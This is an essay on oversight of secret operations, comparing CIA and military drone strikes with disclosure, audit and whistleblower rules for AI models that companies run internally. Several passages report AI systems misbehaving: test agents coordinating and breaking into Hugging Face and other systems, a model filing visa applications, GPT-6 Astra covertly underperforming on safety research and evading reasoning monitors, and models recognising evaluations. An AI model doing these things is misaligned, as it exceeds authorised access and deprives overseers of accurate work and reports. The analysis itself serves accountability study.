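Congress resisted moving drone strikes from the CIA to the military. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said in spring 2013 that the CIA showed patience and care, and that she doubted the military would do as well. That December, a strike in Yemen by the military's Joint Special Operations Command hit a wedding convoy and killed about 12 people, some of them apparently civilians. The next month *The Washington Post* reported that a secret annex to the 2014 spending law blocked money for the transfer. John McCain, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, objected to settling the matter in a spending bill. The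 dispute was about committee power as well as care in targeting, because the transfer would have moved oversight of the programme from the intelligence committees to the armed services committees.

Later presidents alternately loosened and tightened the rules. In 2017 President Trump reportedly restored the CIA's power to carry out strikes itself. President Biden tightened the rules in 2022 and required his own approval for most targets away from war zones. That summer a CIA drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul. Trump reportedly relaxed the rules again in 2025. That December, CNN reported that the CIA had used a drone to hit a dock in Venezuela. Trump confirmed the attack. When reporters asked whether the military or the CIA had carried it out, he said he knew but would not tell them.

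### Traditional military activities

The covert action statute, which requires presidential findings and notice to the intelligence committees, applies to every part of the government, not just the CIA. Most disputes about drones depend on one of its exceptions, which covers "traditional military activities".

Congress never defined the phrase in the statute. Its meaning comes from committee reports, and Chesney traces how it grew. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed that an operation could count as traditional only if the United States was willing to acknowledge it. The Pentagon objected that this would catch long-standing work such as deceiving an enemy before a battle. The compromise of 1991 dropped the demand for acknowledgement of each operation and set two conditions instead:

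- A military commander must direct the operation, and military personnel must carry it out.
- Open hostilities must be under way or "anticipated". They count as anticipated once the president or the defence secretary has approved both the secret operation and the planning for a wider conflict.

The government must also be ready to acknowledge its part in the wider conflict, though it need not acknowledge its part in the secret operation. The Congressional Research Service quotes the conferees as intending "to draw a line" based on whether a military commander controls the operation.

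The second condition excludes very little. Military staffs routinely plan for wars that may never happen, so almost any secret operation can support some plan. The war against al-Qaeda made its first part nearly as easy to meet, because nobody could say exactly where that war was taking place or which groups were in it.

Two identical strikes on the same house in Yemen could fall under different laws. Under CIA command, the strike was part of a covert action, which required a presidential finding, and the intelligence committees oversaw it. Under JSOC command, it could count as a traditional military activity, which needed no finding, and the armed services committees oversaw it. Until late 2013, no law specifically required the Pentagon to notify Congress of each such strike.

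Operators can therefore change overseers without changing the operation. The simplest way is to relabel it, for example as "operational preparation of the environment," a practice the House Intelligence Committee complained about in 2009 and 2016. Chesney thinks the Pentagon was wrong to keep such work from the committee, since the military exception only removes the duty to obtain a finding. An operation that collects intelligence must still be reported to the intelligence committees, whatever else it prepares for. But a committee can make that argument only if it finds out about the operation.

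The military can also lend its people to the CIA for an operation. Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, but Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said on television that the raid was a "Title 50" operation under his command, though he added that the real commander was Admiral William McRaven, the head of JSOC. According to *Covert Action*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the president had signed a finding for the raid and the military had detailed its people and equipment to the CIA. The SEALs had their usual training and their usual admiral, but they were formally taking part in a covert action.

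The paperwork also affected who controlled the records. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that McRaven had ordered files on the raid removed from Pentagon computers and sent to the CIA, where they would be much harder to obtain under FOIA. The CIA denied wanting to avoid FOIA and said the files had always belonged to it because its director had run the operation. Both accounts may be true, since being in charge of the raid gave the CIA a fair claim to the records and the legal means to keep them secret.

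A president can also place military units under CIA command. Press accounts that Chesney cites suggested that JSOC needed Yemen's permission to strike there and the CIA did not, which sometimes gave military units a reason to prefer working under the CIA. If so, the choice of operator affected whether Yemen had to consent to a strike, as well as which congressional committee was told about it.

### Is the problem the law or the committees?

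Lawyers call this the Title 10/Title 50 debate. Andru Wall (2011), a former senior legal adviser to the special operations headquarters for the Middle East, thinks most of it is confused. In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, he points out that the defence secretary holds powers under both titles, which support each other, and that the law doesn't stop soldiers from doing work that looks like spying. He considers an operation military if it is under military command and ordered by the defence secretary. He thinks the trouble comes from Congress, which divides oversight among committees that protect their own jurisdiction. He wants the committees to ask who funds and directs an activity rather than what it looks like.

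Chesney accepts much of this but worries about the operations that end up with weaker checks. He argues that if a secret killing in a country where the United States is not openly fighting poses the same risks whether the CIA or the military conducts it, it should need the same level of approval and similar notice to Congress. He proposed that the president, or at least the defence secretary, approve every such killing, and that the armed services committees hear about these operations, if necessary through a small group of leaders and their lawyers.

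Wall's test is easier to apply, since command and funding are documented, while whether an operation "looks like intelligence" is a matter of opinion. But it lets the executive choose its overseer, because the executive decides who directs an operation. Under Wall's test, the bin Laden raid counts as a CIA operation, but it would have counted as a military one if the president had signed a different document. Chesney's approach makes that choice matter less. The Pentagon and the armed services committees had defeated an earlier attempt to do this in 2003, when the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to require findings for secret military work in countries without an open American military presence. At the end of 2013, Congress adopted part of what Chesney wanted by creating the 48-hour notice requirement for lethal operations outside declared war zones.

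### What the two sets of overseers saw

The intelligence committees' best work on drones went well beyond what the statute required. A former senior CIA official told the Los Angeles Times (*Congress zooms in on drone killings*, 2012) that before 2009 the committees did no oversight of the strikes "to speak of". Feinstein then pressed for a regular review. Once a month, staff from both committees drove to CIA headquarters, watched video of recent strikes and read the intelligence behind each one. They sometimes saw intercepted calls and the CIA's assessment of who had died. By February 2013 Senate staff had held 35 of these sessions, according to a Feinstein press release reproduced in Goldsmith's *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings* (2013).

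Supporters said the reviews had made the CIA more careful, although officials struggled to name anything the agency had changed. One senior staff member could not recall a strike that had seemed inappropriate. Another, who was not an imagery analyst, said staff could only check whether the CIA's description roughly matched what an untrained eye saw. The committee also could not fully judge whether the strikes were legal. Feinstein had been asking since 2010 for the Justice Department's legal opinions on targeted killing and believed there were nine. The committee had seen only two before February 2013, when senators got to read two more about killing American citizens.

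The armed services committees received more formal reporting than the intelligence committees, but apparently less informal consultation. According to *Enhancing Congressional Oversight of DOD Clandestine Activities* (Rudd, 2015), a study by an Army colonel, the law required a quarterly briefing on special operations against terrorists, with an update on each region, the legal authorities, and joint work with other agencies. Rudd looked most closely at a related programme, in which the military pays foreign forces to help fight terrorists. He found that the Pentagon and the CIA had similar formal duties but different informal habits. The CIA sounded out committee leaders before a finding was final and kept officers available for questions afterwards. Pentagon officials told Rudd that they already complied with the law and that further briefings could endanger operations. He thought they were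 treating Congress as an adversary.

The transfer Obama wanted might have made the strikes more visible to the public but weakened private oversight of them. That could help explain why Feinstein resisted it, though resisting it also protected her committee's role.

| Question | CIA strikes | Military strikes outside war zones |
|---|---|---|
| What law permits them? | A presidential finding | Usually Congress's 2001 authorisation to use force, applied through military orders |
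| Whom must the operator tell? | The intelligence committees, normally before a programme begins | The defence committees, now within 48 hours after a strike |
| Who can inspect the records? | The CIA's inspector general and a few cleared committee staff | Military investigators, the Pentagon's inspector general and committee staff; the military publishes some findings |
| Who can judge the conduct? | The president, the CIA's director and the intelligence committees | Commanders, military courts and the defence committees |
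| What follows a wrong? | Rarely any public acknowledgement | Sometimes an admission, a payment or discipline |

The table leaves out civilian courts because they have treated the CIA and the military much alike. After strikes in Yemen killed three American citizens in 2011, relatives sued the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon and two special operations commanders. A federal judge dismissed the claims against all of them in 2014. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the family of two Yemenis killed in 2012, because it would not second-guess the decision to strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that "congressional oversight is a joke".

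### What each operator could admit

The CIA's strikes were an open secret for years. When the ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked for records, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The ACLU told a court that senators at a public hearing had discussed the CIA director's part in approving killings, and that the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee had talked about the programme on television. In March 2013 an appeals court ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records. The agency then acknowledged having them but withheld nearly all, and the courts upheld the withholding in 2016.

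The military gave a much fuller account of a mistaken drone strike than the government gave of a CIA one, but the people who made the decision faced no greater consequences. In January 2015 a strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two al-Qaeda hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama apologised publicly three months later but did not name the agency responsible, which news reports identified as the CIA. In August 2021 a military drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Commanders defended the strike until *The New York Times* visited the house, studied security camera footage and identified the targeted driver as an aid worker. The military then admitted the mistake, and an Air Force general reviewed the strike and presented the main findings to reporters, but nobody lost a job or faced a charge.

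### Counting the dead

For a short time, one disclosure rule covered both the CIA and the military. In July 2016 Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly summary of strikes against terrorists outside areas of active hostilities, whichever agency carried them out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) gave the first totals the same day. It reported that 473 strikes from 20 January 2009 to the end of 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent groups' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

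Officials explained the gap by saying that they had intelligence the groups lacked and that terrorists spread false reports. Outsiders could not test this, because the summary did not break down the figures by year, country or operator. It therefore could not settle Congress's dispute over whether the CIA was more careful than the military. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported another 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, again without a breakdown.

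The Trump administration did not publish a summary for 2017. In March 2019 the president revoked the requirement. The order (Federal Register, 2019) and a White House letter to committee leaders both noted that Congress had since created a similar one. But the newer rules apply only to the defence secretary, who must report every year on civilians killed in military operations and publish the report unless that would threaten national security. Since 2019 no public rule has required the CIA to contribute to any count, so moving a strike from the military to the CIA can now remove its victims from the official record.

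Even the Pentagon's duty to report civilian deaths depends on officials carrying it out. Its report for 2022 appeared about a year late, according to The Nation (2024). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) says the Pentagon delivered its 2025 report on 10 August 2026, more than three months after the deadline. That report acknowledged 153 civilian deaths, up from two the year before. All 153 came from three strikes in Yemen, part of a bombing campaign in spring 2025 that was much larger than a typical drone operation. The total excluded people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under review in February, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals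 U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) says the military had yet to account for dozens of victims.

The Pentagon now has fewer people doing that accounting. Its centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an official report described by The Intercept (2026). Still, the published figure gave senators and journalists something to dispute, and there is no such figure for the CIA.

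### Proposals to move everything to the Pentagon

Some reformers want to end the confusion by giving all this work to one operator. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that the Pentagon take the lead in all paramilitary operations, secret or not. Both the Pentagon and the CIA advised President Bush against it. In 2025 Douglas Livermore proposed a new Pentagon department modelled on the Office of Strategic Services, the American spy and sabotage organisation of the Second World War. He argued that one well-funded body would waste less effort and be easier to oversee.

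The Foreign Policy Research Institute article replied that covert action depends more on secrecy and skill than on money, that only the CIA has internal regulations for it, and that keeping it outside the military lowers the risk of escalation. It cites Vietnam as a warning. The CIA had concluded by 1963 that sending agents into North Vietnam was failing, but the Pentagon took over the programme and lost more than 200 further agents in four years. Since most of the CIA's own agents had also died or been captured, this is better evidence that a new operator cannot fix a bad plan than that the CIA should keep control of covert action.

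Covert action would still require a presidential finding if it moved to the Pentagon, because the statute covers every agency. But military lawyers could easily classify the same work as traditional military activity, which is exempt from that requirement. The move would help accountability only if Congress narrowed the exemption first.

### How far drones are a guide to AI

The legal lesson from drone strikes applies well to AI systems. In 2018 Congress extended the military exception to computer networks by declaring that secret military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, including some that take place where there is no fighting. The NSA and Cyber Command also share a chief and work closely together. Chesney noted in 2012 that the same people might act under either authority as circumstances required, so the rules that applied would depend on formal paperwork.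 In the botnet case, the same team could send the same agent to the same computers under either a military order or a finding.

Moving a drone programme between the CIA and the military was hard because it involved aircraft, bases, crews and foreign governments, and Congress could block the move by withholding money. An AI model is software, so once both operators have approved copies on their networks, a task can move between them with little spending for a congressional committee to notice or refuse.

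Overseers of AI would also have less evidence to work with. After a drone strike, relatives, reporters and local officials could count the dead even when the CIA said nothing, and the government had to explain why its figures differed from theirs. A model that ranks one house above another leaves no such evidence. After the Minab school strike, journalists could establish what had happened to the building, but not whether an AI system had handled the target. If a model's output leads to a name on a watchlist or a change in a foreign database instead of a strike, nobody may know there is anything to investigate.

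The monthly reviews at CIA headquarters would also be hard to copy for an AI system. A few staff could review a month of strikes, but not a month of decisions by a system that makes thousands a day, so they would have to examine samples and rely on test results. Drone video shows where a missile landed but not why an analyst chose the target. Logs could make the samples more informative than that, although the operator decides what to log.

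Obama's 2016 order is the most useful precedent in the drone record because it required reporting of deaths from strikes, whichever agency carried them out. It was also easy to write because people agree on what counts as a death. A similar rule for AI would first have to say what counts as one use of a model.

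## What must a company disclose about systems it runs for itself?

A company must disclose very little about a model it keeps to itself, although laws in California and New York have begun to change that. This matters because the most capable models run first inside the companies that trained them. Staff test them, write code with them and use them for research before customers get access, and some models never reach customers.

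Systems that a company runs for itself can do harm before release. In early May 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on security tasks in a test of an unreleased model. According to an account of a talk by OpenAI researchers, relayed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the agents struggled, began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and ended up sharing partial exploits and dividing the work. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

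### The checks that remain

The public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get records from OpenAI. Constitutional limits on searches and censorship bind governments but generally not private firms. Google and Anthropic have no inspector general. A company may have auditors, but they answer to the managers or directors who hired them.

Ordinary law still applies. People injured by a product can sue, and so can customers whose contracts the company breaks. Once a suit is under way, the company must hand over relevant internal documents and its staff must testify under oath, which is more than a FOIA requester can get from most agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and the Institute for Law and AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* counts that among the more promising existing federal powers for addressing AI risks. Investors can sue over misleading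 statements, even if the company isn't publicly traded, and prosecutors can get search warrants. Customers can also leave, and reporters can publish what insiders tell them.

But if an unreleased model deceives its testers and nobody gets hurt, there is no injured person to sue and no customer to leave.

### What California, New York and the EU require

Three sets of rules now require disclosure in advance. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first such state law in the US. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's text. The third set is the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

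| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10^25 calculations |
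| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
| What only officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | Technical documents, risk assessments and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
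| Internal use | Yes | Yes, on California's model | Mostly not, unless the model is also on the market |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the same model can create a reportable risk when a company runs it but not when the Pentagon lawfully does.

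A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it measures and reduces these risks. This makes the company's own promises legally binding, but the statute doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a company can limit its duties by promising little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied it and said the wording had been ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

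The provisions on internal use are the most novel part of SB 53. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office. The public doesn't see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

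A company must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of these involve death or injury, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports are also confidential, but from 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

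New York's version gives the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, which has experience examining reluctant firms. Large developers will help fund the office.

The European AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. But companies' duties under the EU's AI Act apply to models on the European market. According to a recital to the Act, a developer's own model generally doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Most big developers have signed a voluntary code under which they should assess a model's risks over its whole life, including development, once it is on the market. A company that kept its best model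 for its own researchers could therefore stay largely out of the Office's reach.

The federal government could still override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told his staff to draft legislation that would displace many of them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides them.

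### The rulebook only the companies have read

The federal government has relied on agreements instead. On 4 August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The administration decided not to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

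The known details come from people who were briefed. Nolan describes the framework as covering closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither phrase was clearly defined. Companies can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, though SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) gives the period as at least 30 days. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without the framework's text.

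During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company would have to limit its own employees' access. If so, this would be a rare restriction on a company's internal use of its unreleased model, but it would last a month at most and come at the end of development. The OpenAI agents had started leaving notes for one another while the model was still under evaluation.

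Both supporters and opponents of regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook only the companies know doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. A Semafor columnist offered a milder explanation, that the government does not yet have a well-developed method to hide. That may well be true, but it hardly justifies secrecy, since outside experts could help develop one.

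In Bovens's terms, the framework creates a forum that can question companies, but it doesn't give the public a way to find out what the forum asked or whether a company ignored the answer. FOIA covers the government's copy in principle, but officials could cite classification or trade secrets to withhold it.

### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The two-page text describes four layers of control over frontier models:

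1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

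The Accord's first layer includes training, so it covers models that no customer has seen. In that respect the Accord is broader than the EU's rules, but it is voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as the United States sticking to self-regulation.

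The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

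The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them or sending them to a regulator. If an auditor found serious faults, the directors could therefore read about them and do nothing. The company would have broken only the last promise in the Accord, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept that one.

In October the task force also told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", it warned, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies have some reason to heed the warning, because the government buys a great deal from them and can make things difficult for them. But no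 statute requires them to report such incidents to the task force or sets a penalty if they don't.

### A report OpenAI did not have to write

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. To investigate, researchers gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

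The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, but it worried that the model did worse work without saying so and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

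Astra was on the market by then. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, one of its release documents, had acknowledged the related weakness that the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. It also found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, but a reader of the overview would not have guessed that the model was quietly doing poor work on safety research.

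An outsider probably could not have forced OpenAI to release the November report. The strongest legal basis is California's rule on models that deceive their developer, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that a half-hearted piece of research doesn't subvert its controls or show a higher risk of catastrophe. If the rule did apply, OpenAI would have had to send the state a confidential report within 15 days. The European AI Office could have asked for documents, but it would have needed to know what to ask for. Researchers, customers and minority-party members of Congress had no power to demand the test results.

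OpenAI deserves credit for publishing something so unflattering, and the disclosure was more detailed than anything the CIA or the NSA has published about a model's failures. But OpenAI also chose the tasks, the measure and the date. Outsiders can see the 10% and 16% figures but not what else the company looked at.

### A model the public never got

The second case is harder in some ways. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

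The law required even less disclosure in this case. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6.1 Astra, so California's public model report was not due. The EU's duties mostly begin when a model reaches the market. If staff kept using the model inside the company, OpenAI's next quarterly filing to California's emergency office should summarize the catastrophic risks, if OpenAI assessed them. Nobody else has a right to that summary. Whether staff kept using it is probably the most important fact about a model that deceives people more and strays from its tasks, but the public doesn't know, and outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

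Still, the company gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, without a regulator ordering it to, and OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A sceptic can reply that outsiders know only about the one model the *Journal* covered, and don't know how many others narrowly passed.

### Employees who speak

Much of this disclosure depends on employees. SB 53 protects those who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not those who go to a reporter. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53's protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming must rely on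 California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and a model can behave very badly without anyone breaking a law.

In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take away equity that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, refused to sign although most of his family's wealth was at stake. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's equity. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but it does not appear to have become law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

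Even so, these employees can speak more freely than people at the CIA. A researcher who tells a newspaper about a shelved model may be fired or sued for breach of confidence, but an intelligence officer who tells one about a classified model can go to prison.

### Who should audit, and what they would need to see

Outside auditing is the most developed proposal for closing the gap between what companies know and what others can check. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues compare AI companies with firms that must have their accounts audited by outsiders. An auditor can read confidential material and publish a conclusion, which avoids the objection that full transparency would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including internal use, security and how managers make decisions, because a model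 can cause harm even if it never reaches a customer.

They describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which nobody can yet carry out. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which they say matches the best of today's practice, for frontier AI generally, and want the companies closest to the frontier to reach the second level soon.

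Their concern about independence applies to the Accord because the company picks the auditor and presumably pays it. They propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI firms. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. The Accord's known terms include none of these measures, and the December deadline left companies three months to choose an auditor in a field that barely exists.

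The proposal has some support from both parties. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's and now advises Anthropic, jointly asked Congress to require audits of safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, found its results less useful because the model so often recognised that it was under evaluation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this differs in kind from older secrecy. A court could make a sentencing program transparent by forcing its maker to publish the method, but publication doesn't help much when the system can game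 its own evaluation. Rost presents this as a hypothesis based on six cases rated by a single analyst, and admits that AI companies' voluntary commitments may look weak simply because the companies designed them that way.

The OpenAI report suggests that auditors could still find useful evidence. Staff first noticed the problem in ordinary work, and matched tasks then confirmed it. An auditor who can read months of real work logs and interview the people who use a model may learn more than one who gets a copy for two weeks of tests. That is a reason to give auditors access to internal use.

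### How far competition and courts can stand in for a mandate

Defenders of private operators have a serious argument. A customer who distrusts one frontier developer can buy from another, whereas there is only one CIA. Companies can't claim the state secrets privilege for themselves, and they don't have sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it consents. Their staff can resign and talk. If one firm collapses or behaves recklessly, the others carry on.

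The main criticism is that a company reports on itself, using its own measures, and that voters did not give it the job. A general or agency head answers to an elected president and depends on Congress for money. A company's directors answer to investors, who may prefer an early launch to a careful one. Competition disciplines companies, but it also pushes them to move faster.

The defence holds up fairly well for products on sale, because customers, competitors and injured people can all see the product. It is much weaker for internal use, because customers cannot abandon a model they have never heard of and rivals do not test it. Of the safeguards the defenders list, only whistleblowers work reliably for internal systems, and the law protects them least well. California's quarterly summaries are a start because they at least give a public official something to review, but it is unclear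 whether anyone in the emergency office can tell a good summary from an empty one.

### The botnet case: a company acting alone

If the AI agent's developer decided on its own to send the agent to clean the infected computers, the developer would be committing a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids anyone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and has no exception for people who mean well. Most states and many other countries have similar laws. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims of hacking pursue their attackers, but both failed. In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised incentives for private firms to help disrupt hostile networks, but a strategy can't amend a criminal statute, and no new exception appears to have become law.

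The company can lawfully remove the malware from its own machines and from those of customers whose contracts allow it, and it can give the FBI the list of infected computers. It can also ask a judge for an order against the criminals' servers and domain names, as Microsoft did with Trickbot, though such an order normally cuts the criminals off and doesn't permit the company to enter the victims' machines.

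If the company goes ahead anyway and the agent wipes the clinic's patient records, the clinic has better legal options than in any of the government scenarios. The Act lets victims sue for harms that include interference with medical care, and it can cover computers outside the United States. A judge can order the company to produce the agent's log. But the clinic would still have to learn who was responsible, and the company would have good reason not to tell it. California's incident-reporting requirement would probably apply only if somebody had died or been injured.

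This law is a poor fit for the test models that escaped in 2026, because prosecutors must prove intent. A company that orders its agent to break into strangers' computers has that intent, but a company whose agent escapes a test and breaks into Hugging Face probably does not. The victim would then have to sue for negligence and prove it from the company's own records.

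## Who answers when a company runs a system for the government?

The agency normally answers for an AI system that a company supplies, because the agency decides what to use it for. But the company often holds the records, employs the people who understand the system and negotiates limits on its use. How well the agency can explain its use of the system therefore depends partly on a private contract that few outsiders read.

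### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agency buys its staff access to a model that runs on the company's servers or a cloud provider's. The agency is the operator, but the company can still change or restrict the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which briefly refused some of its requests because of safeguards meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice.

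Some agencies buy AI as a continuing service, in which the vendor supplies the outputs as well as the software, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A company that runs a model and sends the agency a daily list of suspicious shipments is doing part of the operator's work.

A company can also adapt a model to run on the government's own classified computers. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon is clearly the operator, and Anthropic knows very little about what the model is doing.

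Under the third arrangement, the company supplies people, as Anthropic reportedly did when its engineers helped the NSA use Mythos. The agency remains the operator as long as its officials give the instructions, but outsiders can rarely tell who gives them.

The Energy Department owns Los Alamos National Laboratory and sets its mission, but Triad National Security, a private partnership of two universities and the research organisation Battelle, runs it. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Triad employs the scientists who use the model, so Triad is the operator in most day-to-day work. However, the White House budget office's AI rules apparently do not cover a laboratory's own uses.

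### Work that only officials may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines "inherently governmental" functions as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Federal purchasing rules have long listed examples, such as commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and setting agency policy. Contractors may advise on these functions and prepare material for them.

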